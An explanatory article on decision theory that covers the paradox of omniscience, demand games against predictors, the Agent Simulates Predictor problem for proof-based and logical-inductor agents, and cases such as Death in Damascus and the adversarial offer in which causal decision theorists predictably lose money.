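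The political scientist Steven Brams called this effect the "paradox of omniscience". *The Paradox of Omniscience and the Theory of Moves* (1983) considers all 78 games in which two players have two options each and can rank the four outcomes without ties, ignoring differences that come only from relabelling the players or their options. In Chicken and five others, a player who knows that their opponent is omniscient can secure their own best outcome while the opponent gets something worse than its best. This requires both the opponent's omniscience and the player's knowledge of it. In Chicken, a driver who didn't know that the other was omniscient might well swerve.

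In two other games, the ordinary player can exploit the omniscient one but only gets their own second-best outcome. Both players would prefer a different outcome, but they can't reach it because one is omniscient and the other knows it. Foresight can therefore leave both players worse off, as well as shift gains from one to the other.

Brams suggests that we can see the omniscient player as accepting a loss in exchange for information about the future. In Chicken, this information is valuable because it prevents a crash with a driver who was going to go straight anyway. Omniscience can also be a plain advantage. *Game theory and omniscience* (2023) gives the example of players who leave everyone worse off because each tries to do what is best for the others. An omniscient player would avoid this mistake.

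### How accurate must the predictor be?

Writing 9 is dangerous if the predictor might fail to foresee it. Suppose that the predictor foresees a 9 with probability *p* and otherwise expects an equal split and writes 5. Then:

- Writing 9 earns 9*p* on average, because the human gets $9 if the predictor foresees it and nothing otherwise.
- Writing 5 earns a certain $5, because the predictor writes 5 in either case.

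Writing 9 is better if *p* is above 5/9, or about 0.556. One might expect a more modest demand to be safer, but it needs a more accurate predictor:

| Number written | Accuracy needed to beat a sure $5 | Average earnings if *p* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.833 | $4.50 |
| 7 | 0.714 | $5.25 |
| 8 | 0.625 | $6.00 |
| 9 | 0.556 | $6.75 |

A player who writes any number above 5 gets nothing if the predictor writes 5. A player who takes this risk should therefore demand the most that a predictor who foresees the demand will still concede.

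Gram_Stone's variant uses numbers from 0 to 3, with a pot of $3. The interesting choices are 1 and 2. Writing 1 earns $1 whether the other player writes 1 or 2. Writing 2 earns $2 if the other player writes 1 and nothing if they write 2. If the predictor foresees the human's number with probability *p* and otherwise gets it wrong, writing 2 earns 2*p* dollars on average, which is better than a sure $1 if *p* is above 1/2. This threshold is slightly lower than 5/9 because the safe choice, 1, earns only half as much as a successful 2.

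Gram_Stone presents this as a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with 1 as cooperating and 2 as defecting. Commenters point out that it is closer to Chicken. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is the better choice whatever the other player does, but here the best response to a 2 is a 1. The game differs slightly from Chicken because a player who writes 1 gets $1 either way, while a driver who swerves would prefer the other to swerve too.

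These thresholds assume that the predictor acts on its forecasts, but an unreliable predictor may have reason not to. Suppose it forecasts a 9 but thinks the human wrote 9 with probability *r* and 5 otherwise. Writing 1 earns it $1 in both cases, and writing 5 earns it $5(1 − *r*) on average, so it should write 1 only if *r* is above 0.8. A human who demands 9 therefore needs a predictor that is both reasonably accurate and confident in its forecast.

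### What people do in the laboratory

*From ultimatum to Nash bargaining* (Fischer, Güth and colleagues, 2006) reports an experiment in which pairs of players divided 100 units of money. The first player named a demand. With probability *w*, which both players knew, the second player learned the demand and could accept or reject what was left. Otherwise the second player named a demand without knowing the first, under the usual rules of the demand game. Sixty people, mostly economics and business students in Berlin, played 60 rounds each with changing partners.

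As in the original game, any two positive demands that add up to the whole pot form an equilibrium. To predict which one selfish players would choose, Fischer and colleagues used *risk dominance*, which favours the equilibrium that is less risky when players are unsure what the other expects. For a pot of size *P*, it selects a first demand of *P*/(2 − *w*). This is half the pot if the second player never learns the demand and rises towards the whole pot as *w* approaches 1.

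| Probability that the second player learns the demand | Predicted first demand | Average first demand | Rejections by informed second players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.6 | 50.3 | 0% |
| 0.3 | 58.8 | 50.5 | 1% |
| 0.7 | 76.9 | 55.7 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 90.9 | 58.6 | 22% |

The predicted demand rises smoothly, whereas in the simple calculation above it jumps from 5 to 9 at an accuracy of 5/9. This is because the second player in this model also adapts. If *w* is high, a second player who hasn't learned the demand expects it to be large and asks for less than half. In the experiment, these players asked for 44.9 units on average when *w* was 0.9 and 49.5 when it was 0.1.

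First players asked for more when the second player was more likely to know their demand, but they used only a small part of the advantage the theory gave them. The most common demand was exactly 50 at every value of *w*. Their caution may have been wise, because when *w* was 0.9, informed second players rejected more than a fifth of the demands, even though rejecting left them with nothing. Those who rejected were not maximizing their money, so second players might have rejected a demand of 90 even more often.

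A small dislike of unequal splits would be enough to explain such a refusal. Suppose a player values their own dollars and subtracts *k* for every dollar the other player gets. Accepting $1 when the other gets $9 is then worth 1 − 9*k*, which is negative if *k* is above 1/9. With *k* = 0.2, the player would refuse a demand of 9 but accept a demand of 8. An opponent could still exploit a perfect predictor with these preferences, but would get a dollar less. Commenters on Gram_Stone's post make the related point that a God who likes to punish greed is playing a game with different payoffs.

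Leaders had a clearer advantage in an experiment by Huck and Müller (2000), which Fischer and colleagues describe. Followers received a signal of the leader's choice, and the signal was sometimes wrong. When errors were rare, followers responded as if the signal were always right, and leaders quickly learned to exploit this. The advantage disappeared only when errors were common. People can evidently follow a leader whose choice they see imperfectly, but many resist when the leader openly asks for most of the money.

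### Can a rock win?

Several commenters deny that a rock can win anything. It has no preferences, so $9 is worth nothing to it, and it has nothing to lose in a car crash. One of them adds that if a rock can win at Chicken, then gravity wins against everyone who decides not to jump off a roof.

But the example doesn't depend on the rock. A driver who panics or has slow reactions will also fail to swerve, and a person who writes 9 out of habit will also get $9. Unlike the rock, these people care about the outcome, but they do as well as it does for the same reason. To say that one player earns more than another would have in the same position, we only need to know what the game pays whoever is in that position. The demand game specifies this, unlike gravity's "game".

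A commenter on *LDT (and everything else) can be irrational* argues that an opponent that really is just a rock gains nothing from the game. If somebody painted the number and put the rock there, the commenter says, that person is the real player and is trying to manipulate the predictor. But that person still gets the $9 by presenting the predictor with a fixed number. A predictor that gives its best response will write 1 however the number got there, because every other choice pays nothing. If it instead had a policy of giving in to natural rocks and refusing planted ones, the result would depend heavily on whether an agent could pass itself off as a natural rock.

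The predictor still gains $1, so one commenter denies that it has lost at all. It earns less than its opponent, but that is a poor test of how well it played, because nobody facing a $9 rock could earn more than $1. A second $9 rock in its place would earn nothing. Writing 1 is also the rational choice in the ordinary sense, since it is the best response to a 9.

The human's 9 is harder to excuse in this way, since the human chose it because of the predictor's abilities. In Fischer and colleagues' experiment, both sides asked for about half when the second player had only a 10% chance of learning the first demand. So a player who can't predict could expect to get about $5 from the same human who leaves the perfect predictor with $1.

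## When does more computing power make an agent poorer?

In the demand game, the player with perfect foresight gets $1 because it works out the other player's number and adapts to it. An agent in Newcomb's problem can similarly lose money if it is clever enough to work out the prediction before choosing. The AI researcher Gary Drescher proposed this case, called *agent simulates predictor* (ASP), in April 2010, simplifying versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Wei Dai and others had discussed.

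The predictor in Newcomb's problem usually has much more computing power than the player. Drescher's predictor has too little to simulate the player in detail, but it knows which decision theory the player follows and how powerful the player is. The player follows UDT and can simulate the predictor completely. The sums are the usual ones, and the game goes like this:

1. The agent simulates the predictor and learns that the opaque box holds some amount *X*.
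2. The agent is now certain of *X*. It stays certain when it imagines taking one box and when it imagines taking both.
3. One box is therefore worth *X* and both are worth *X* + 1,000, so the agent takes both.
4. The predictor can't simulate all this, but it doesn't need to. The agent's argument works for any *X*, so the predictor can follow it without knowing what *X* is. It forecasts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty.

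The agent gets $1,000. It accurately simulated the predictor, which correctly forecast that the agent would take both boxes. A program that only says "one box" gets $1,000,000, because even a weak predictor can predict its choice. A UDT agent too slow to simulate the predictor could do just as well, since it would still regard the forecast as depending on its choice.

As in the demand game, the usual form of policy selection doesn't help, because the agent learns what is in the box by calculating rather than looking.

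The predictor reaches its forecast by reasoning about the agent, and it would have reached a different one about the program that outputs "one box". So it is not, as some say, just a rock with "two boxes" written on it. Other readers have found the story contradictory, because the predictor foresees the agent's choice but the agent treats the forecast as the same whatever it chooses. The agent is right that the forecast has only one value. If it makes a mistake, the mistake is to conclude that the forecast has nothing to do with how it chooses.

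### Agents that search for proofs

Researchers have written the players as programs to check that the loss doesn't depend on an informal description of the problem. These programs reason by searching for proofs, so following them requires a little knowledge of logic.

A *formal system* consists of axioms and rules of proof precise enough for a computer to check every step. *Peano arithmetic* (PA) is a formal system for reasoning about whole numbers. *ZFC*, the standard axioms of set theory, is much stronger and covers nearly all of ordinary mathematics. A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and *sound* if everything it proves is true. ZFC proves that PA is sound. PA can't even prove that ZFC is consistent, because it would then prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out for any consistent system of this kind.

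Let A() be the agent's output (1 for taking one box, 2 for taking both) and U() the resulting payoff. A *proof-based agent* has the source code of every program in the game. It looks for proofs of statements such as "if A() = 1, then U() = 1,000,000" and takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. A *bounded proof search* checks only proofs up to a certain length.

This method has a problem because the agent will take only one of the actions. In logic, an "if" statement with a false first half is true whatever its second half is. So if the agent takes both boxes, the statement "if A() = 1, then U() = 42" is true. *What a reduction of “could” could look like* explains why such an agent can still work. Most of the statements it proves have false first halves, but the agent makes the first half of the highest-payoff statement true by acting on it.

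This doesn't protect the agent from undervaluing the actions it rejects. If it proved early on that it would not take one box, it could go on to prove that one-boxing pays nothing, and then reject one-boxing for that reason. Logicians working on these agents call such proofs *spurious*. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* prevents them with a rule called "playing chicken with the universe". The agent has a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reveals whether any given program ever stops, so it can find out whether a proof of any length exists. It then proceeds as follows:

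1. If the system proves that the agent will not take some action, the agent takes that action at once.
2. Otherwise, it finds a proved payoff for each action.
3. It takes the action with the highest one.

In that model, the program that fills the boxes runs A() and puts in the million if the answer is 1. The system can therefore prove from the program's text that taking one box pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,000. If it also proved that taking one box pays $42, it could prove that the agent doesn't take one box. But the agent's opening rule would then make it take one box, and the system would have proved something false. A sound system can't do this, so the agent finds only the two correct payoffs and takes one box.

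The link between the agent's choice and the forecast is easy to prove here because the predictor runs the agent's program. According to a comment on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, there was still no good account of problems like ASP, where such proofs are hard to find.

### Slepnev's version of the problem

Slepnev turned ASP into programs in 2011. His agent checks every proof up to length *M* and takes the action with the highest proved payoff. His predictor checks proofs up to a much smaller length *N* and fills the opaque box if it proves that the agent will take one box. It also has an extra axiom, which says that the agent's formal system is consistent. This lets the predictor reason as follows:

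1. The agent has time to simulate the predictor, so it will prove that the opaque box holds some amount *X*.
2. It will therefore prove that one box pays *X* and that both pay *X* + 1,000.
3. It would take one box only if it had also proved that one box pays at least *X* + 1,000.
4. Having taken one box, it would then have proved two different payoffs for the same action, so its system would be inconsistent.
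5. By the extra axiom, this can't happen. The agent will take both boxes.

The predictor can reach this conclusion without simulating anything, so *N* can be far smaller than *M*. Giving the agent a larger *M* doesn't change the argument, which fails only if the agent is too weak to complete the simulation.

### Two proofs with the same ingredients

A later model dispenses with the extra axiom, since ZFC already proves that PA is sound. It also shows that a proof-based agent can win when the two systems are the other way round:

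| | Agent searches | Predictor searches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trusts predictor | ZFC proofs up to length *N* | All PA proofs | One box, $1,000,000 |
| Agent simulates predictor | All PA proofs | ZFC proofs up to length *N* | Both boxes, $1,000 |

The agent follows the same procedure in both cases. It looks for a proof that some action pays $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0. It takes the action from the first proof it finds, or both boxes if it finds none. The predictor looks for a proof of what the agent will do and stops at the first one it finds. It fills the opaque box if that proof shows that the agent takes one box, and otherwise leaves it empty.

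Both results depend on a lemma about programs with a known time limit. Suppose that a program A outputs 1 or 2, and that ZFC has a short proof that it stops within *N* steps. "Short" here means a length of about log *N*, which is roughly the number of digits in *N*. Then ZFC also has a short proof that:

A() = 1 if and only if PA proves that A() = 1.

One direction follows from the soundness of PA: if PA proves that A() = 1, then A() = 1. For the other direction, suppose that A() = 1. Then PA can prove this with a proof that lists every step the program takes until it stops. If *N* is a trillion, this proof has up to a trillion steps, but ZFC can prove that it exists without listing them, and a number like a trillion takes only 13 digits to write.

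#### The agent that trusts the predictor

When the agent searches ZFC proofs and *N* is large enough, it wins in four steps:

1. By the lemma, ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes one box exactly when PA proves that it does, which is when the predictor fills the box. The agent can therefore prove that one box pays $1,000,000 and both pay $1,000.
2. The agent finds no proof of a $1,001,000 payoff. If it found one for taking both boxes, it would take both. ZFC would then prove that the agent took both and got $1,001,000, and also that it got $1,000, which is impossible if ZFC is consistent. The same argument rules out a proof that one box pays $1,001,000 or that both pay $1,000,000.
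3. In its search for $1,000,000, the agent therefore finds only the proof about one box, and it takes one box.
4. Because the agent's search is finite, PA can prove that it takes one box by writing out the whole search. The predictor finds such a proof and fills the opaque box.

In this case, the predictor has more computing power and can follow everything the agent does. The agent can't follow the predictor's search, but it doesn't have to, because it can prove in general terms that the forecast will match its choice.

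#### The agent that simulates the predictor

Now the agent searches all PA proofs, and the predictor is limited to ZFC proofs of length *N*. The lemma applies to the predictor instead, since the predictor is now the program with a time limit:

1. Whatever the predictor forecasts, PA can prove that it makes this forecast by writing out its search.
2. If it forecasts one-boxing, PA proves that the opaque box is full and that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000. The agent finds this proof in its first search and takes both.
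3. If it forecasts two-boxing, PA proves that the opaque box is empty and that taking both pays $1,000. It doesn't prove that anything pays more, so the agent eventually reaches this proof and takes both.
4. The agent therefore takes both boxes whatever the forecast is. ZFC has a short proof of this, so the predictor finds it and leaves the opaque box empty.

As in Drescher's informal version, the agent knows exactly what the predictor will do, and the predictor knows only that the agent will work this out. The agent would be $999,000 richer if it were a program that always took one box.

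An agent that searches all PA proofs for one payoff before searching for another needs a halting oracle, since there are infinitely many proofs to check. The result also holds without oracles if both players' searches are finite and the agent's is much longer, or if both players have oracles and the agent's is more powerful.

### Is taking both boxes a mistake?

The agent that simulates the predictor can reasonably defend taking both boxes. It reasons in PA, which can't prove that the predictor's system, ZFC, is consistent. As far as the agent can prove, the predictor might be using contradictory axioms and could forecast anything. A player with no reason to think the forecast matches their choice should take both boxes, as they should if a coin toss determines whether the opaque box is full.

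Slepnev's version is open to a similar complaint, because the predictor has an axiom about the agent's consistency but the agent has no such axiom about the predictor. Adding one wouldn't help, because if each system proved the other consistent, each would also prove its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem both would be inconsistent.

But an agent can have good reason to believe something it can't prove. Most mathematicians are confident that ZFC is consistent, and a forecast only has to be right slightly more than half the time for one-boxing to have the higher expected payoff in the original calculation. An agent that used probabilities instead of proofs could therefore regard the predictor as reliable.

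Even then, the agent would have a problem if it also ran the simulation. If it found that the opaque box was empty and trusted the predictor, it would conclude that it was going to take both boxes, not that the opaque box would have been full if it took only that one. An agent that assigned probabilities might also treat two-boxing as evidence that the predictor's axioms were inconsistent, in which case the box could be full and taking both would look very profitable. One such design's author raised this possibility and had no proof that the agent would take one box.

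The defence therefore explains why this agent can't prove that it should take one box, but not why anyone should build an agent that decides this way. To win, the agent must prove that if it takes one box, the predictor will forecast this, without first proving what the forecast is. The predictor must also be able to follow the agent's reasoning.

### Deciding before the simulation

Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, but none has become standard. Much of this work appeared on the forum LessWrong, whose *Agent Simulates Predictor* topic page is still a stub. The newest post it lists is from January 2019.

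Nesov suggested that the agent decide quickly, using only a small part of its computing power. Suppose the predictor can follow 1,000 steps of the agent's reasoning and the agent can run a million. If the agent settles on one box within its first 500 steps, the predictor can see the decision. The agent can still simulate the predictor, but it no longer uses the result to choose.

For this to work, the agent must find an early proof that the predictor will forecast one-boxing *if* the agent takes one box, without finding a proof that the predictor will forecast one-boxing regardless. Nesov proposed a limited form of playing chicken to keep the forecast unpredictable during the early steps. Other participants objected that any forecast can be proved by simulating the predictor. The length of that proof is proportional to the predictor's running time, so an agent that checks all proofs of that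 length will find it. Nesov replied that the agent would stop long before then, but he had no general method for deciding when.

Slepnev said he would like a decision theory in which the agent automatically proves that using any proof longer than *N* leads to only $1,000, and therefore chooses on the basis of a shorter one. He said the theory in his model couldn't do this. An agent could safely find the long proof and then ignore it, because only using the proof does harm, but nothing in this agent's procedure makes it ignore a valid proof of a higher payoff.

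Drescher devised two variants to test agents that stop early. In one, the agent must output a complete simulation of the predictor before saying "one box" or "two boxes", or it gets nothing. An agent that evaluates its whole output at once can't prove that any output pays more than zero until it has finished the simulation, and by then it knows the forecast.

The designer of one early-stopping agent replied that the agent could divide its output into parts, settling on "one box" first and working out the simulation afterwards. The predictor could follow the agent up to that decision and then prove that no later calculation would change it. The agent would need a way to choose how to divide its output and how much computing power to use on each part. It would also have to be confident that it would complete the simulation correctly, which is hard for a proof-based agent to establish about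 itself. Leaving the simulation to a simple separate program might help.

Drescher's other variant is harder. The rules of the game are encrypted, and the complete simulation is the key. The agent doesn't know that it is playing Newcomb's problem until it has worked out the prediction, so it can't decide early. The designer had no good answer. The agent could use what it learned from the simulation to read the rules, but set it aside when reasoning about the predictor. This doesn't answer Drescher's question of what principle the agent would use to choose which conclusions to set aside.

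### Choosing a policy from an early state

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Abram Demski, 2017) extended policy selection from observations to calculations. The agent uses a *logical inductor*, an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. It works like a market in which traders bet on which statements are true. Before a calculation finishes, the inductor can give a possible result a probability between 0 and 1, just as a person might guess whether a large number is prime.

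The agent runs the inductor for a short time and uses its early probabilities to choose a policy for acting on whatever it calculates later. In ASP, early enough probabilities still leave the forecast uncertain, but they may already reflect that agents who take one box usually find the million. The policy "take one box, whatever the simulation shows" then looks best. If the predictor can follow this early stage, it will fill the box, and the agent can then complete the simulation without changing its choice.

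It is hard to choose how early the state should be. A very early inductor has learned little, so its probabilities may be close to nonsense. A later one has better probabilities, but they may already reflect the forecast. In ASP, the inductor must have learned that one-boxing earns more, but not yet what is in the box. The post leaves open whether there is a principled way to choose such a state. In a comment, the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested starting from a still earlier state of the inductor, but how early that state should be is also unresolved.

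Wei Dai proposed a different theory, UDT2. In the discussion of *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?*, he says he thinks it handles ASP better than the previous version of UDT, but that it is less elegant than he had hoped.

### Proofs in one direction

Another proposal changes the predictor. Slepnev did not specify what the predictor does if it finds no proof about the agent. In this version, it looks only for proofs that the agent takes one box, and fills the opaque box if and only if it finds one. This predictor resembles FairBot, a program that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate.

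An agent can win against this predictor if it is easy to prove that the agent takes one box whenever the opaque box is full. The argument uses Löb's theorem, which says that if a system proves "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it also proves the statement itself:

1. If there is a proof that the agent takes one box, the predictor fills the opaque box.
2. If the opaque box is full, the agent takes one box.
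3. So if there is a proof that the agent takes one box, the agent does take one box.
4. By Löb's theorem, there is a proof that the agent takes one box. The predictor finds it if its search is long enough, and fills the box.

The agent and predictor don't simulate each other endlessly, because neither has to run the other's program. But the UDT agent in ASP doesn't satisfy the condition in step 2, because it takes both boxes if it proves that the opaque box is full. So the agent has to change as well as the predictor.

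An agent could adopt the rule "take only the opaque box if you can prove that it is full". It works against the new predictor, but it doesn't compare payoffs. If someone always filled the opaque box, whatever they expected the agent to do, an agent following the rule would still leave $1,000 behind. A good general agent would have to recognise when its own choice affects the forecast, which is the problem that the proofs were supposed to solve.

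### Learning over many rounds

An agent might also learn to take one box by playing many times. A comment on *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?* imagines a long sequence of ASP games in which both players gain enough computing power each time to work out what happened in all the earlier games. The predictor, a logical inductor, eventually learns the agent's policy from the agent's past choices, however the agent's program works, so an agent that keeps taking one box will keep getting the million.

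The commenter cites *asymptotic decision theory*, which uses logical inductors and studies how agents perform over an endless sequence of problems. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* presents the theory as possible progress, but identifies several problems with how it currently works and basic questions about its performance that remain open.

Demski and the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy disagreed about how much it helps an agent to face the problem repeatedly. Kosoy argued that a learning agent will discover that taking one box now makes the predictor fill the box later. In her view, if the agent cares so little about the future that it still takes both boxes, then it prefers taking both.

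Suppose the predictor expects the agent to repeat its previous choice. Taking both boxes once then gains $1,000 now but loses $1,000,000 in the next round. This is worthwhile only if the agent values a dollar in the next round at less than $0.001 now.

Demski replied that this doesn't cover a predictor that is already accurate in the first round. If both players have time to think before the game begins, and the predictor can study the agent's program, an agent that would take one box earns more in the first round, so impatience is no reason to take both. The final round is also a problem, because an agent that knows there are no more rounds has no future reward to protect. It takes both boxes, and the predictor foresees this. The same reasoning then applies to the round before, and so on back, so the agent may lose the million in many rounds.

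Kosoy doubted that the agent could be much more powerful than a predictor that was right from the start, because such an agent could calculate the forecast and do the opposite. Demski agreed that it could, but saw no reason for it to do so, since it gains from being predictable.

Demski then suggested that the agent could spend the start of its thinking time practising on smaller problems. It would treat each one as a separate game, with no later rounds to consider, and might learn that deciding early sometimes gets a better result. This would give it a reason to stop before completing the simulation. But it might learn this too late for the predictor to see its decision. In that case, Demski thought, it could probably do no better than take both boxes.

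Kosoy found this fairly reasonable and outlined a model in which an agent learns to limit its own calculations. The agent and predictor play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly. The agent's cooperation corresponds to one-boxing, and the predictor's to filling the box. At the start of each round, the predictor sees the agent's current state and tries to simulate it. The simulation succeeds if the agent runs only programs that the predictor has enough computing power to follow. If the simulation fails, the predictor might, for example, defect by default.

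The agent can learn from experience that the predictor cooperates whenever the agent cooperates and avoids programs that need a lot of computing power. If mutual cooperation is worth 2 and mutual defection is worth 1, this guarantees the agent 2. The agent might also learn exactly how the predictor responds to each of the agent's states, as it would by simulating the predictor. But this knowledge guarantees only 1, because it doesn't tell the agent which state it will be in. If the agent chooses the course with the best guaranteed payoff, and the predictor can't be exploited, the agent will eventually cooperate and avoid those programs.

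## When does a coin toss or a flat refusal beat careful reasoning?

In the problems so far, the winning players (the one-boxer, the hitchhiker who pays and the person who writes 9) would all do badly if the predictor were wrong about them. Other predictors gain at the player's expense when they are right, as a goalkeeper does by diving the correct way. A player facing one of these should either toss a coin, to be hard to predict, or always refuse to play. An agent that reasons carefully by CDT may do neither.

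### An appointment with Death

The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced *Death in Damascus* in 1978. Death tells a man in Damascus that they have an appointment the next day, in either Damascus or Aleppo. Death chose the city long ago by predicting where the man would be, and he can't change it. His predictions are very reliable. If the man is in the city Death chose, he dies. Otherwise he lives for many years.

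Survival counts as 10 and death as 0, and *d* is the man's probability that Death will be in Damascus. Under CDT, going to Aleppo is worth 10*d* and staying is worth 10(1 − *d*). If the man decides on Aleppo, his decision is evidence that Death will be there too, so *d* falls and staying looks better. If he then decides to stay, *d* rises and Aleppo looks better again. Arbital's *Death in Damascus* notes that this can send some decision theories into an infinite loop.

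The man will probably die in whichever city he chooses, so the story doesn't yet favour one decision theory over another. Arif Ahmed's *Dicing with Death* (2014) adds a merchant who, for a small fee, will toss a fair coin to pick the city. Death can foresee that the man will accept the offer, but not how the coin will land. A man who pays therefore survives about half the time.

A CDT agent won't pay for the coin, however small the fee. Lu sets out Ahmed's proof in *On Dicing with Death*. The coin gives the agent an even chance of avoiding Death, wherever Death is, so it is worth 5 minus the fee. The values of the two cities, 10*d* and 10(1 − *d*), add up to 10, so at least one of them is 5 or more. The agent therefore always values one of the cities above the coin, goes there for free and almost certainly dies.

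### A sure $40

Spencer and Wells devised a similar case without a coin in *Why Take Both Boxes?*. A player may take box A, box B or an envelope that contains $40. A reliable predictor called the Frustrater has already divided $100 between the boxes. If it predicted that the player would take one of the boxes, it put the $100 in the other. If it predicted that the player would take the envelope, it put $50 in each box.

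An agent who follows causal decision theory never takes the $40 envelope. The boxes always contain $100 in total, so at least one has an expected value of $50 or more. But the agent almost always opens an empty box, while someone who takes the envelope without thinking gets $40 every time.

Some defenders of CDT attribute the envelope's appeal to caution, since many people would rather have $40 than an even chance of $100. But if the Frustrater is nearly always right, the envelope pays much more on average than picking a box, so even someone who doesn't mind risk could have reason to prefer it.

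Spencer, in *An argument against causal decision theory*, tries to avoid relying on intuitions about the envelope by adding an earlier choice. An agent can enter one room and receive $35, or enter another and face the Frustrater. A CDT agent knows that she would pick an empty box in the second room, so she takes the $35. She could make the same choice even if the Frustrater were much less reliable. If it split the money evenly a fifth of the time, and she found the full box in a fifth of the remaining cases, she would expect only $26 from the second room.

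Spencer thinks the agent is right to take the $35, given what she knows about herself. Her mistake is being someone who would leave the envelope behind. A perfectly rational agent shouldn't need protection from her own later choices, so she should prefer a room where she can be sure of $40 to one where she can get only $35. Spencer calls this the *Guaranteed Principle* and concludes that CDT is false because its followers violate it.

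Rejecting CDT in this case is compatible with taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Spencer and Wells favour two-boxing, but they give up the usual dominance argument for it. However, in *Newcomb, Frustrated*, Borchert and Spencer combine the two problems into one to show how hard it is to reconcile two-boxing with taking the envelope.

### Two boxes for sale

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) applies the idea to a sale, called the *adversarial offer*. A seller has two boxes priced at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

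Let *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the buyer's probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, the first box and the second box. Under CDT, he reasons as follows:

1. The first box contains money unless she predicted that he would buy it, so its chance of containing money is *p*₀ + *p*₂. For the second box, the chance is *p*₀ + *p*₁.
2. The three probabilities add up to 1, so these two chances add up to 1 + *p*₀. At least one of them must be 1/2 or more.
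3. Buying that box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so he should buy it.

But the box he buys contains money only if the seller was wrong. On average he gets 0.25 × $3 − $1, a loss of 25 cents. Someone who never buys loses nothing, and an EDT agent also refuses. After paying, the CDT buyer agrees with the seller that his box is worth less than a dollar, because he now takes his own choice into account.

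Oesterheld and Conitzer then make the loss certain. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will sell the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale if the buyer pays her 20 cents. He could refuse both offers and lose nothing, but he can't commit to that on Monday. He knows he will follow CDT on Tuesday and buy a box. On Monday, he treats that purchase as an event to forecast, so he expects to lose 25 cents from it and pays the 20 cents instead.

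This is a *Dutch book*, a set of deals that guarantees a loss to anyone who accepts them. The buyer's use of CDT on Tuesday makes it possible. If he followed EDT on Monday but expected to follow CDT on Tuesday, he would still pay.

A causal decision theorist might reply that an agent can reasonably change its view of a choice over time. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent would pay to bind itself to taking one box before the predictor examines it, but afterwards it takes both. The examination explains this change, because after it the agent can no longer affect the prediction. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that nothing similar happens between Monday and Tuesday.

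Spencer doubts that a sure loss over two decisions proves that either was irrational. In an example based on one of Ahmed's, an opaque box contains $50 if a predictor expected the player to take it alone, and a $50 debt otherwise. The player takes either this box alone or this box and another containing $10, and must then bet on whether the predictor was right. Taking one box and betting against the predictor would guarantee a gain of $25. A CDT agent may instead take both boxes and bet on the predictor, which guarantees a loss of $15. Spencer compares the agent at the two moments to two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma, who each choose reasonably but together get a bad result. This defence doesn't cover the choice between the two rooms, because there the agent would, at both moments, value any plan for the second room at more than $35.

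### Losing the same game forever

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong devised a repeated game in which a CDT agent keeps losing without noticing. In each round, the player says "zero", "one" or "leave". Leaving ends the game and earns nothing. If the player names a number, a predictor tries to forecast it. If the forecast is correct, the player loses 1 and plays another round. If it is wrong, the player wins 3 and the game ends.

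The CDT agent treats the forecast as unaffected by its choice and names whichever number it thinks the predictor is less likely to have forecast. It therefore estimates that it has at least an even chance of winning, which makes playing worth at least 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. This is better than leaving, so it plays, loses and repeats the same calculation.

If the predictor is right with probability *r* in each round, the agent loses *r*/(1 − *r*) rounds on average before it wins. Its average total is therefore 3 − *r*/(1 − *r*), which is negative if *r* is above 0.75. At 99% accuracy, the average total is −96. Against a perfect predictor, the agent never stops losing, while a player who always says "leave" loses nothing.

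Some readers objected that this is a failure of learning and not of CDT. They argued that after a hundred losses, any sensible agent should conclude that the predictor can predict its choices. Armstrong's answer is that the problem lies in how a CDT agent uses its beliefs. We can draw a causal model as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. Here, one arrow runs from the agent's way of thinking to its choice and another runs to the forecast, which is why the two match. To evaluate a choice, CDT removes every arrow that leads into it. This cuts the connection between choice and forecast, even if the agent's diagram was correct.

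An agent using Armstrong's proposed fix, *ACDT*, makes the same cut but then considers adding arrows from its choice to anything else in the diagram, including the forecast. It keeps the diagram that best predicts its experience and then chooses by the usual CDT method. After a few losses, it adds an arrow from its choice to the forecast, expects to lose again and leaves. It only has to believe that this diagram predicts better, not that its choice affects the past. In the same way, an agent that has tried both options in Newcomb's problem will learn to take one box.

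The fix requires experience, and a buyer who receives the adversarial offer once has no earlier rounds to learn from. He could study other buyers' results, but an agent of this kind must first learn that those results are evidence about its own. Armstrong suggests that better starting beliefs could speed up this learning.

*Cheating Death in Damascus*, by Levinstein and Soares, makes a similar diagnosis without relying on experience. It uses Ahmed's coin to argue that CDT agents consider too few of the ways the world might depend on their choices, and offers FDT as the remedy. An FDT agent treats Death's prediction as depending on its own decision procedure, so it expects to meet Death in whichever city it chooses outright and pays for the coin instead.

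### Deliberating until beliefs settle

Many causal decision theorists reply that these calculations stop too soon. If making up your mind changes your beliefs about the predictor, you should calculate again with the new beliefs. In the procedure that Lu describes, the man in Damascus starts with some probability of choosing each option. He works out which option is best, but becomes only slightly more inclined towards it. This changes his beliefs about where Death is, so he repeats the calculation. He stops when he is equally inclined towards the two cities and certain not to pay for the coin. Each city is then worth 5, and the coin slightly less.

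The man still has to choose a city. According to Harper, the man's reasoning has turned him into a chance device. The philosopher James Joyce thinks he may now pick either city, using any tie-breaker he likes. On both views, his final choice seems random to him. If Death can't foresee it either, the man survives half the time and doesn't need to pay a merchant.

Wolfgang Schwarz, in a blog post also called *Dicing with death*, shows how the results depend on what Death can foresee:

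| Death can foresee | CDT agent's average | EDT agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor the tie-break | 5 | 5 minus the fee |
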